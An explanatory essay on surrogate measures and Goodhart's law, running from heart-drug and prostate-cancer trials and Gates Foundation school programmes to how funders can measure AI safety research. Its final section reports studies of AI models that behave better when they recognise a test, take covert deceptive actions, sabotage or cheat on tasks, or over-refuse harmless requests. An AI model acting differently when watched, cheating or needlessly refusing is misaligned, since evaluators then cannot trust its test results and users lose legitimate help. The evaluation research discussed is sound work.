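After a heart attack, many people have extra, irregular heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that these heartbeats are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death. Cardiologists in the 1980s therefore expected drugs that suppressed the extra beats to save lives. Two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, were on sale in the United States before anyone had tested whether they prevented deaths, and their manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them.

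The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), sponsored by the US government's heart institute, was the first large test. Each patient first received a drug to see whether it stopped their extra heartbeats. Only patients whose extra beats responded entered the main comparison, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. The trial therefore compared survival only among patients for whom the drug had already succeeded by the proxy measure.

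On 11 April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim data. It found that 56 of 730 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*). The institute stopped that part of the trial within weeks. The totals below are from the final analysis, which Journal Watch (1991) summarised.

| | Drug | Placebo |
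|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeats | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Over an average of ten months, the drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, and later found that it raised the risk of death too.

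The manufacturers' interests made the mistake worse. Maloney noted that their advertisements had played down the drugs' known ability to cause dangerous rhythms. But doctors can also generalize too far from a proxy's failure. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that cardiologists have wrongly applied the CAST result to people with other kinds of heart disease, although everyone in the trial had recently had a heart attack.

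### Why correlation is not enough

The extra beats really did predict death, and the drugs really did suppress them. As Fleming and DeMets put it, "a correlate does not a surrogate make". A doctor needs to know whether a treatment's effect on the proxy predicts its effect on the outcome, and that can fail in several ways:

- The proxy is a sign of the disease and does no harm itself, so removing it leaves the disease as it was.
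- The disease does harm by several routes, and the treatment blocks only the one that the proxy measures.
- The treatment helps by a route that the proxy doesn't measure, so a useful treatment looks useless.
- The treatment does harm in some way that has nothing to do with the disease.

Fleming and DeMets considered unexpected harm the most important reason a proxy fails to track the outcome. They cite a combined analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. A later trial of one drug, simvastatin, lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Cholesterol was the proxy in both cases, so whether it is a good proxy depends on the treatment.

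An invented example shows how a proxy can correlate well with survival while the treatment kills people.

| | No drug | Safe drug | Harmful drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with few extra beats | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Deaths among patients with few extra beats | 2% | 2% | 7% |
| Deaths among patients with many | 8% | 8% | 13% |
| Deaths overall | 5.6% | 2.6% | 7.6% |

In every column, patients with few extra beats die less often than patients with many. Both drugs improve the proxy by the same amount. But the harmful drug raises every patient's risk of death by five percentage points, which a trial that counted only extra beats would miss.

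In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a standard that rules this out. A valid surrogate, by his definition, is one where a test for any effect of the treatment on the surrogate is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. Let T be the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment a patient received. In simplified notation, the main conditions are:

- P(T | S) ≠ P(T): the surrogate tells you something about the outcome
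- P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S): once you know the surrogate, the treatment tells you nothing more

The safe drug meets the second condition, because a patient with few extra beats has a 2% risk of death with or without it. The harmful drug does not meet it, because the same patient's risk is 7% with the drug and 2% without.

Few real proxies could meet this standard, since the whole effect of the treatment would have to pass through the surrogate. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the standard very high and probably unrealistic. It is also difficult to verify, because a small trial will often have too few patients to detect an effect that bypasses the surrogate. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the conditions can also hold by coincidence when something else, such as a patient's general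 health, influences both the surrogate and the outcome.

### How regulators compare many trials

Statisticians now prefer to check how well the proxy, or surrogate, has predicted the outcome in earlier trials. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) describes the method. For each past trial, the analyst estimates the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome, then fits a line through the pairs. The trial-level R² measures how much of the variation in effects on the outcome is explained by effects on the surrogate. An R² of 1 means that the effect on the surrogate would have predicted the effect on the outcome in every trial.

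Suppose that past trials of drugs for some disease give this line:

- percentage fall in deaths = 0.5 × percentage fall in surrogate − 5

A drug that lowers the surrogate by 30% should reduce deaths by 10%, but one that lowers it by 10% should not reduce deaths at all. Because results scatter around the line, a drug has to lower the surrogate by more than 10%, perhaps by 20%, before we can reliably predict any benefit. This minimum is called the *surrogate threshold effect*. A new drug that lowered the surrogate by 15% would then need a trial that counted deaths.

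The strength of evidence required depends on who is deciding. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a drug for a serious disease if its effect on a surrogate measure is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and can require the company to test for that benefit afterwards. Agencies that decide whether a health system should pay for a drug are often stricter. According to Weir and Taylor, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence wants evidence for the link between the surrogate and the outcome, and an estimate of its uncertainty. It does not accept a correlation between the two across individual patients as sufficient by itself, particularly from a single trial. Germany's equivalent agency uses numerical cut-offs.

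Past trials can still mislead when a new drug works differently from the old ones. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets warned that lower blood pressure was good evidence of benefit from diuretics, an old class of drug, but might not be for the newer calcium channel blockers. ALLHAT, a trial with more than 33,000 patients, compared the two in 2002. Patients had about the same rate of heart attacks and coronary deaths on either drug, but more heart failure on the newer one. Blood pressure was a better proxy than Fleming and DeMets had feared, but it did not predict the difference in heart failure.

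A research funder could build a similar record from its finished programmes. Each data point would compare how far a programme raised an early measure, such as the number of teams using a new tool, with what the programme eventually achieved. Ten programmes would give a rough trend line at best, but most funders don't have even a rough one.

### A disputed proxy for preventing prostate cancer

In 1993 American researchers began testing whether finasteride, a drug that shrinks the prostate, could prevent prostate cancer. They planned to give healthy men the drug or a placebo for seven years, then biopsy their prostates and count the cancers.

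The case for this proxy was mostly practical. A trial that counted deaths or symptomatic disease could have needed more than 50,000 men, and using biopsy results instead cut that number to a third. Supporters of the proxy could also argue that avoiding a diagnosis is itself a benefit, because many diagnosed men have surgery or radiation that leaves them impotent or incontinent.

Fleming and DeMets objected that most of these cancers never hurt anyone. About 30% of men over 50 have a small prostate cancer, but only 9% develop clinical disease and under 3% die of it. The drug might prevent harmless cancers and leave the fatal ones. It also changes the size and texture of the prostate, which could alter what a biopsy finds.

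In 2003 the researchers reported prostate cancer in 18.4% of the men on finasteride and 24.4% of those on placebo. But aggressive-looking cancers were more common with the drug, at 6.4% against 5.1%. Researchers later attributed much of this increase to the biopsies, because finasteride shrinks the prostate and a needle is more likely to hit a tumour in a smaller gland. By 2013 about 78% of the men in each group had survived for 15 years. In a 2019 follow-up, 42 men in the finasteride group and 56 in the placebo group had died of prostate cancer, a difference that could be due to chance.

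The biopsy was therefore a fair proxy for diagnosis but an unproven one for death. A man has some reason to take finasteride if he mainly wants to avoid cancer treatment, but little if he wants to live longer. Some of the apparent dispute about the proxy was a disagreement about which outcome the trial should have tried to predict.

### What happens when people select or reward by a measure

Researchers change what they do when a funder counts their papers. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

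Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms. The distinction is useful because each has a different remedy.

**Regressional.** A funder that picks the highest scores also picks the luckiest ones. Suppose that a panel's score for a proposal is its true value plus random error:

- score = true value + noise

If both parts follow a bell curve and don't depend on each other, and the noise averages zero, then:

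- expected true value = average + [variance of true value ÷ (variance of true value + variance of noise)] × (score − average)

When true value and noise have equal variance, the best guess is that merit and luck each contributed half of a high score's excess over the average. If proposals average 60 and the winner scores 90, its expected true value is 75. If the noise has three times the variance of the true value, which is plausible when reviewers agree as little as the NIH's do, the expected true value is 67.5.

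The winning project is still the most promising, but a funder that expected a score of 90 will think it has underperformed, even if nothing went wrong. To get an unbiased estimate, the funder can ask a second panel that hasn't seen the first scores to rate the winners again.

Choosing projects by score works less well if applicants with weak projects exaggerate more. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies errors that depend on the true value. In its bell-curve model, choosing higher scores still leads to higher true values as long as true value varies more than the error does. Otherwise, it can lead to lower true values. If the true value has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, the fraction becomes (1 − 1.5) ÷ (1 + 4 − 3) = −0.25, so each extra four points of score means one point less of true value on average.

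El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that selecting too strictly on a measure can do harm if extreme errors are more common than extreme true values. As a rough guide, if the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, selecting less than about the top half could be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Nobody knows whether errors in judging research are distributed like this. If scientific value is just as uneven as the errors, with a few discoveries worth more than all the rest, a funder has more reason to keep choosing the top scorers.

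**Extremal failure** occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails at the extremes. Among typical biologists, someone who publishes six papers a year may well achieve more than someone who publishes two. But Ioannidis, Klavans and Boyack (2018) found scientists who had each put their name to more than 72 papers in a year, or one every five days. At that rate, the count probably reflects a field's authorship practices more than discoveries. A funder can reduce the risk by treating all counts above some ordinary level as equal.

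A proxy can predict an outcome without causing it. Good laboratories often attract partners abroad, so the number of foreign partners may predict good work. But if a funder requires every applicant to have three, laboratories will add partners without getting any better. The proxy in CAST failed in much the same way, since the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats without reducing the risk of death. The best check is to introduce the requirement for a random half of applicants and compare the two groups' results.

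In the **adversarial** case, people whose goals differ from the funder's learn how to score well on the measure, much as some researchers mentioned Alzheimer's in unrelated grants once there was more money for it. In an example from the EA Forum, staff at a university that bases promotions on the number of papers can split one paper into three. A funder can make this harder by changing its measures, checking a random sample by hand, or using some measures that applicants can't influence.

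The evidence that researchers respond on a large scale is less settled than the anecdotes suggest. In the 1990s, Australia began to reward universities partly for the number of their publications. Linda Butler (2003) found that output then rose fastest in less-cited journals. But Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017) re-examined the case and concluded that the quality of Australian research had improved.

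*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that ordinary regression to the mean is not really what Goodhart meant. The second objection is historically correct, but a funder still has to allow for luck, which affects its choices even when every applicant is honest.

### The Gates Foundation's small schools

From 2000 the Gates Foundation spent about $2 billion on American high schools. Much of the money went to opening small schools or dividing large ones, in the hope that teachers who knew their students would keep more of them in school. Supporters could point out that small schools were common among those with the best results.

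They were also common among the schools with the worst results, and simple statistics explains both. If students' scores have a standard deviation of σ, the average for a school with n students will vary by chance with a standard error of:

- standard error = σ ÷ √n

Let σ be 100 points, and suppose that every school is equally good, with an expected average of 500.

| | Small school | Large school |
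|---|---|---|
| Students tested | 25 | 400 |
| Standard error | 20 points | 5 points |
| Chance of an average above 530 | 6.7% | About one in a billion |
| Chance of an average below 470 | 6.7% | About one in a billion |

In a state with 1,000 schools of each size, about 67 small schools would average above 530 and another 67 below 470. No large school would average that high or that low. Someone who looked only at the top of the ranking would conclude that small schools are better.

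Wainer and Zwerling (2006) found this pattern among 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania. The 50 smallest schools were 3% of the total but accounted for six of the 50 highest-scoring schools and nine of the 50 lowest-scoring. The foundation had other reasons for favouring small schools, including research on attendance and dropping out, so nobody can say how much the statistical mistake influenced its choice.

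Bill Gates wrote in his 2009 annual letter that many of the small schools had not improved their students' achievement in any significant way. The foundation had done better with new schools than with attempts to change existing ones, and the disappointing schools had often changed little about their staffing, teaching or culture. By then the foundation had shifted its focus to teachers.

Better evidence arrived soon afterwards. New York City had opened more than a hundred small high schools between 2002 and 2008, partly with the foundation's money. When a school had too many applicants, the city's admissions system in effect drew lots for some of the places. In a study the foundation paid for, the research organisation MDRC compared students who won a place this way with those who lost. Winning raised the share of students who graduated in four years by about nine percentage points, from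 62% to 72%, and college enrolment by about eight points. Abdulkadiroğlu, Hu and Pathak (2013) also used the lotteries and found gains in test scores, graduation and college enrolment.

These results are strong evidence because a lottery decided who got in. They don't show that size was the cause, since the schools were also new, had chosen their own staff and often worked with outside organisations. The ranking had been poor evidence for small schools, but it didn't show that they were a bad idea. The foundation needed a lottery study to find out whether the schools helped students, and it had moved on to other work before the first results came in.

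### Rewarding teachers by their ratings

In 2009 the foundation began the Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching, a programme to improve teaching by measuring it. Three school districts, in Florida, Tennessee and Pennsylvania, and four groups of charter schools in California took part. They rated teachers by combining classroom observations with estimates of how much each teacher's students had learned. The schools were supposed to use the ratings to decide whom to train, promote, pay more or dismiss.

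Through 2016 the programme cost about $575 million, of which the foundation paid $212 million. In *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2018), the research organisations RAND and the American Institutes for Research compared changes in students' results at the seven sites with changes in similar schools in the same states. They found that the programme had not achieved its goals for test scores or graduation, particularly for low-income minority students, who also gained no better access to the most effective teachers.

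The ratings themselves had some value. In a separate Gates project, researchers had randomly assigned classes to teachers and found that teachers with higher earlier ratings did raise test scores by more, about as much as the ratings predicted. That is better validation than most research funders have for any of their measures. But the experiment showed only that the ratings could distinguish more effective teachers from less effective ones, not that schools would act on the ratings or that doing so would help students.

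The sites rated most teachers highly and dismissed few for poor performance. Principals have a reason to be generous to teachers they will work with the next year, especially when a low rating could lead to dismissal. Schools elsewhere were introducing similar evaluations at the time, which may have improved the comparison group and hidden some benefit. RAND's design couldn't separate these explanations. It would have been cheaper to start with a few schools, chosen at random from those willing to take part, and check whether students learned more before extending the programme.

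### Citations and journal prestige

Research funders most often measure research by how many times other papers cite it and by the prestige of the journal that published it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give citations as an example of a proxy several steps from its goal. We want good scientists, so we look for scientific impact, which we measure by counting citations.

The usual measure of a journal's prestige is its impact factor:

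- impact factor for 2025 = citations in 2025 to items from 2023 and 2024 ÷ number of articles published in 2023 and 2024

A few papers can dominate this average. If a journal publishes ten articles, one with 80 citations and the other nine with 20 in total, the journal's impact factor is 10, although those nine average about two citations each. Larivière and colleagues (2016) found that in 11 well-known journals, 65% to 75% of the articles had fewer citations than their journal's impact factor. A funder that judges applicants by the journals they publish in is therefore mostly rewarding them for citations to other people's papers.

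Counting citations to the applicant's own papers avoids that mistake but not others. Scientists cite work because it is useful, but also because it is famous, convenient or wrong. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared psychology, economics and general-science papers that other teams had tried to replicate. The papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that succeeded, and only 12% of later citations to them acknowledged the failure. The sample was small, but the result is a reason not to treat citations as evidence that a finding is true.

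Citations are a more reliable measure when averaged over many papers, because chance differences between papers tend to cancel out. *The Metric Tide* (Wilsdon and colleagues, 2015), a British review, compared citation measures with the grades that expert panels had given to individual publications in a national research assessment. It concluded that the measures could not replace the panels. Traag and Waltman (2019) used grades from the same assessment and found much closer agreement for whole institutions, especially in physics. A funder could therefore reasonably use citations to compare two large physics programmes, but not two young physicists with five papers each.

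Much of the evidence on how to fund research has this weakness too. The studies of the NIH's review scores and of Howard Hughes investigators, for example, relied partly on citations. If citations favour fashionable subjects, a funding method that backs fashionable subjects will look better than it is.

Two international agreements ask institutions to stop relying on these measures:

- The **San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment**, published in 2013, tells funders not to use journal-based measures to judge individual papers or people. More than 20,000 people and organisations have signed it.
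- The **Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment**, published in Europe in 2022, commits its signatories to rely mainly on expert judgement, with numbers in a supporting role. It also asks them to abandon inappropriate uses of the impact factor.

Signing takes little effort, and a reviewer who no longer sees the impact factor can still recognise a famous journal's name. Wellcome has gone further by requiring the institutions it funds to commit publicly to fair assessment.

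The main alternative is a *narrative CV*, in which applicants describe their contributions in prose instead of listing papers and scores. It lets them include software, datasets and the people they have trained. Most of the evidence is from surveys of whether applicants and reviewers like the format, and no good study seems to have tested whether it picks scientists who go on to do better research. It may favour people who write well about themselves. In 2021, 171 Dutch academics signed a letter against their country's reforms, arguing that vaguer criteria would make careers depend on politics and harm young scientists.

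It is reasonable to worry about relying on expert reviewers instead of citation data, because reviewers often disagree. But the weakness of expert review doesn't make citation data a good measure. A funder could compare reviews done with and without citation data by randomly choosing which panels see it, then asking specialists ten years later to judge the winners' work without knowing how the winners were chosen.

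### A checklist for any proxy

How much evidence a funder needs depends on what it will do with the proxy. Fleming and DeMets accept unproven surrogates for deciding whether a drug deserves a large trial, but rarely for deciding whether it works. Similarly, a funder can use a weak measure to choose which projects to look at more closely, but should require much more evidence before it ends a programme or ties pay to the result.

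1. **What outcome does the proxy replace?** Write it down, with a date by which someone will measure it directly in at least some projects.
2. **Have changes in the proxy predicted changes in the outcome?** A correlation between projects at a single moment doesn't answer this.
3. **Was the earlier evidence about this kind of work?** Look again if the method, the people or the setting is new.
4. **How could a project improve the proxy and still fail, or do harm?** Ask someone who would like the project to stop, and measure the most likely harm directly.
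5. **How much of a high score is luck?** Check how many observations it is based on, look at both ends of the ranking, and reduce extreme scores towards the average.
6. **Will the proxy go beyond the range in which anyone has tested it?** If so, set a ceiling above which a higher score earns nothing.
7. **Who gains when the number rises, and can they change it without doing better work?** Have someone else collect it, or check a random sample.
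8. **Is there a second measure that nobody is rewarded for?** If the first rises and the second doesn't, find out why before paying for more.
9. **What result would make the funder drop the proxy?** Decide before the first results arrive, and name the person who will check.

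## Measuring progress in AI safety research

AI safety funders have to measure progress with proxies, because the outcome they most want to prevent is a disaster that hasn't happened. They can't test a proxy the way a cardiologist can, by running a trial that counts deaths. The proxies that are easiest to collect are also the least directly related to that outcome.

| Measure | What it captures | What else can move it |
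|---|---|---|
| Researchers, money and papers | Effort | Relabelled work, papers written by AI |
| Safety benchmarks | Scores on a fixed set of tasks | General improvement in AI |
| Behavioural tests | What a model does in a staged situation | The model's recognition of the test |
| Repairs of known failures | How much of a measured fault a method removes | Luck, training to the test |
| Incidents | Harm or near-harm outside a test | Wider use, more disclosure |

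### Researchers, money and papers

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research. The main funders expected to give roughly three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. In the best-known count of papers, which is older, Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, around 2% of all AI research.

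These figures help a funder judge whether there are enough researchers to use its money. But they measure effort rather than progress, and depend on what people call safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) observe that work often gets the label because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. They also warn that scientists have a reason to present ordinary AI research as safety research when they apply for grants.

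Papers are becoming an even weaker measure of progress because AI systems can write them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented and tested ways of training safer models. They wrote a short paper on each method before testing it, 1,601 papers in all. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the project paid its human researchers $150 an hour. At that price, a grantee could produce as many papers as it needed to satisfy a funder that counts them.

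### How closely safety benchmarks follow general ability

A safety benchmark looks like a more direct measure, because it scores the AI system instead of the researchers. Ren and colleagues asked whether such scores show anything that a test of general ability would not. They worked in five steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
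2. Rescale each test so that the models' average is 0 and the variance is 1.
3. Find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. Here it accounted for 71% of the variation in scores.
4. Use those weights to give each model a single capability score.
5. Rank the models by capability and by a safety benchmark, and calculate how well the two rankings agree.

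In symbols, where z is a model's rescaled score on a test, w is the test's weight and n is the number of models:

- capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂
- rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

The second formula holds when no two models tie. Suppose that five models, listed from most to least capable, rank second, first, third, fifth and fourth on a safety benchmark. The squared differences between the two rankings add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 0.8.

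The table gives some of the results. A higher safety score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to have lower safety scores.

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answer questions on long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
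| TruthfulQA | Avoid repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Give answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoid social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resist attempts to get past its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoid harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Avoid echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology section | Lack knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

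For comparison, the average correlation between two tests of general ability was 0.68. By that standard, TruthfulQA and ETHICS also measured general ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely tracked capability and the computing power used in training.

They suggest that benchmarks of moral knowledge follow capability more closely than benchmarks of behaviour do, but they advise against trusting that distinction without measuring. Two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, show why. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. Another, the calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The reason is that the Brier score has two parts:

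- Brier score = (calibration error)² + refinement

Refinement is small when a model is nearly always right, even if its confidence is badly calibrated. Three hypothetical models that each give the same confidence on every question can illustrate this.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Share of answers that are right | 60% | 90% | 95% |
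| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Refinement | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.0475 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Model C has the best Brier score even though it is the only overconfident model. A funder that wanted well-calibrated models but compared them by Brier score would reward accuracy instead. Using the calibration error removes this problem and takes no extra work.

### Why a high correlation is a problem for a funder

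TruthfulQA measures something worth improving, since models should repeat fewer falsehoods. But if scores rise whenever companies build larger models, they will rise without the funder's money.

Suppose a grantee develops a training method that raises a model's score from 60 to 66. A year later, a new model scores 72 without the method and 73 with it. The grantee could truthfully report that the score was 60 before its method and is now 73 with it. But the method accounts for only one of those 13 points on the current model, and the grant may have paid for a six-point improvement that lasted a year.

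The remedy is to test the same model with and without the method, and to repeat the comparison on each new generation. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep doing this voluntarily, because researchers followed earlier norms of this kind less over time. A funder can instead make the comparison a condition of the grant.

A high correlation between general ability and safety isn't always a reason to stop funding the research. A fault that larger models won't have can still hurt people who use today's models, and a cheap repair may be worth funding even if it is useful for only a year. The correlation also doesn't prove that general ability produces safety, because the companies with the most computing power may have spent the most on safety training.

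A low correlation with capability doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good either, since one that gave out scores at random would have a correlation of about zero. The strong negative correlation for biological weapons follows almost automatically from counting knowledge as danger. But it does show why a funder shouldn't expect general progress to make AI safer overall, because the same training that reduces false answers can also make a model more useful to a poisoner.

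### What studies of newer models found

Ren's figures are out of date because they describe older models, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. Studies of later models have mostly found weaker links between capability and safe behaviour.

*PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily AI agents choose a dangerous option when one is available. The correlation between a model's safety and its rating on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, was only about 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both had high ratings, but Gemini was among the models that chose the dangerous option most often, while Claude chose it less often than most.

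*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents and found that the correlation between capability and its misalignment measure depended on which models it included. The correlation was −0.45 for the first 21 models, +0.07 for 19 models added later, and −0.16 for all 40. Models from different companies differed in safety even when they had similar scores for general knowledge. A funder that had seen only the first 21 models would have thought the relationship between capability and misalignment much stronger than it was across all 40.

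These results don't overturn Ren's, because both newer studies tested what agents do, and Ren had also found low or negative correlations for several tests of behaviour. But the newer results mean that a funder should recalculate the correlation every year or so, with current models.

It is also unclear whether different safety benchmarks measure the same thing. Capability benchmarks largely do. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten capability benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied a similar analysis to 134 models and eight safety benchmarks. One factor accounted for only 47% of the variation, and three together accounted for 77%.

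One of the three factors is how strictly a model refuses requests. Models that did well on HarmBench, a test of refusing harmful requests, nearly always did well on the similar SORRY-Bench, with a correlation of 0.89. But scores on both tests had correlations of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises models for refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. A grantee could therefore raise a model's HarmBench score by making it refuse more of everything. TruthfulQA belonged to a second factor that was almost unrelated to refusal.

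*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found the same pattern in a larger set of 56 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks with the same label tended to rank models consistently, but safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. The safety benchmarks may disagree because a word like "safety" or "fairness" covers several separate properties, rather than because anyone built them badly. Either way, a funder can't average a grantee's safety scores and treat the result as one quantity. It should name the property it is paying for and also measure the likely side effect, such as needless refusals.

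### When a model recognises the test

A behavioural test puts a model in a staged situation and records what it does. For example, evaluators might let an agent find a document saying that its owner will restrict it if it does too well in an exam, then see whether it fails on purpose. Such a test comes closer to measuring the outcome than asking the model questions about ethics does, but only if the model would act the same way when nobody was testing it.

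In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. In one of them, o3, the rate of covert actions, such as hiding information or secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4%. After the training, however, the models remarked more often in their reasoning that someone was probably testing them, so the lower rate might not mean that they would behave as well outside tests.

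To test whether awareness of being tested affected the models' behaviour, the team varied how much of it appeared in their reasoning. Increasing it reduced covert actions, and decreasing it led to more of them. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models getting better at spotting tests. Anthropic reported a related result that month for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved more often in some tests when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests.

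Simple arithmetic shows how large the effect could be:

- measured rate = share of tests recognised × rate when recognised + share not recognised × rate when not recognised

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the model recognises | 20% | 80% |
| Misbehaviour in tests it recognises | 2% | 2% |
| Misbehaviour in tests it doesn't recognise | 15% | 15% |
| Measured rate of misbehaviour | 12.4% | 4.6% |

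In this invented case, the measured rate falls by almost two-thirds, but the model is no safer. In ordinary use, where it has no test to recognise, it would misbehave 15% of the time both before and after.

Evaluators can report separate rates for runs in which the model mentions a test and runs in which it doesn't. This comparison can mislead, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the scenarios it recognises may also be the most far-fetched. Apollo and OpenAI made a fairer comparison by changing the model's awareness of being tested within the same scenario. Evaluators can also reject any improvement that comes with more test recognition, as Chen and colleagues did with larger models.

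Apollo's experience with Claude 4.6 suggests that funders should now give a bad test result more weight than a good one. A model that sabotages a task in a test has shown that it can do so, though it may have believed the scenario was fictional. Good behavior is harder to interpret, because the model may be safe or may have noticed that it was being tested.

### When a measure reaches its ceiling

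Some tests stop showing differences between models because the models get nearly everything right. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, 11 of the 22 models with jailbreak scores refused every request in one test, so the test could not rank those 11.

A model that gets a perfect score on a safety test can also still be dangerous. If a model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a model with that rate would refuse all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). At that rate, a service that received 100,000 such requests a day would comply with about 1,000 of them.

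When models already score close to the maximum on a benchmark, it takes many questions to detect a small difference between them. Halving a failure rate from 2% to 1% would be a real achievement, but a funder would need to test each model on about 2,300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it, according to the formula researchers use to set the size of medical trials. Many benchmarks have only a few hundred questions.

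The non-profit evaluator METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, but the measure has reached its upper limit. METR times skilled people on each task, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated.

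The higher estimate is about 24 times the lower one. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to six months, that gap represents from a year and a half to more than two years of progress. Counting a cheating run as a failure could understate the model's ability, since it might have completed the task without cheating, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do.

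How a run is scored matters most near the upper limit of what a test can measure, because the result there depends on only a few tasks. Suppose a test has only five tasks longer than 20 hours, and a model completes four of them, two by cheating. Its success rate on those tasks is 80% if cheating counts and 40% if it doesn't, so excluding the cheating lowers the estimated task length at which the model succeeds half the time from above 20 hours to below.

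Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Timing three people on each of 50 tasks that take 100 hours each would cost $2.25 million at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. A funder that relies on a test should therefore start paying for a replacement while most models still fail the current one.

### Scoring the repair of known failures

Chen and colleagues offer the most detailed example so far of how to score research on making models safer. They chose ten faults that researchers could already measure, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and inventing facts. For each fault, five AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes using it to train a small open-weight model, received a score and tried again.

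The score for one benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

- gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a score from 60% to 80% closed half the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each. With three benchmarks, that is the cube root of the three shares multiplied together.

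| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap closed on each of three benchmarks | 80%, 80%, 0% | 40%, 40%, 40% |
| Ordinary average | 53% | 40% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 40% |

The first method would score higher on an ordinary average even though it does nothing on one benchmark, while the second scores higher on the geometric mean because it improves all three. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly made a model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

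For each fault, the researchers used a second benchmark, hidden from the agents, to check that a method had done more than fit the benchmarks it was developed on. The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. Most of the gains also appeared in Petri, a system that tests models for misbehaviour in staged conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents tried to improve only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over.

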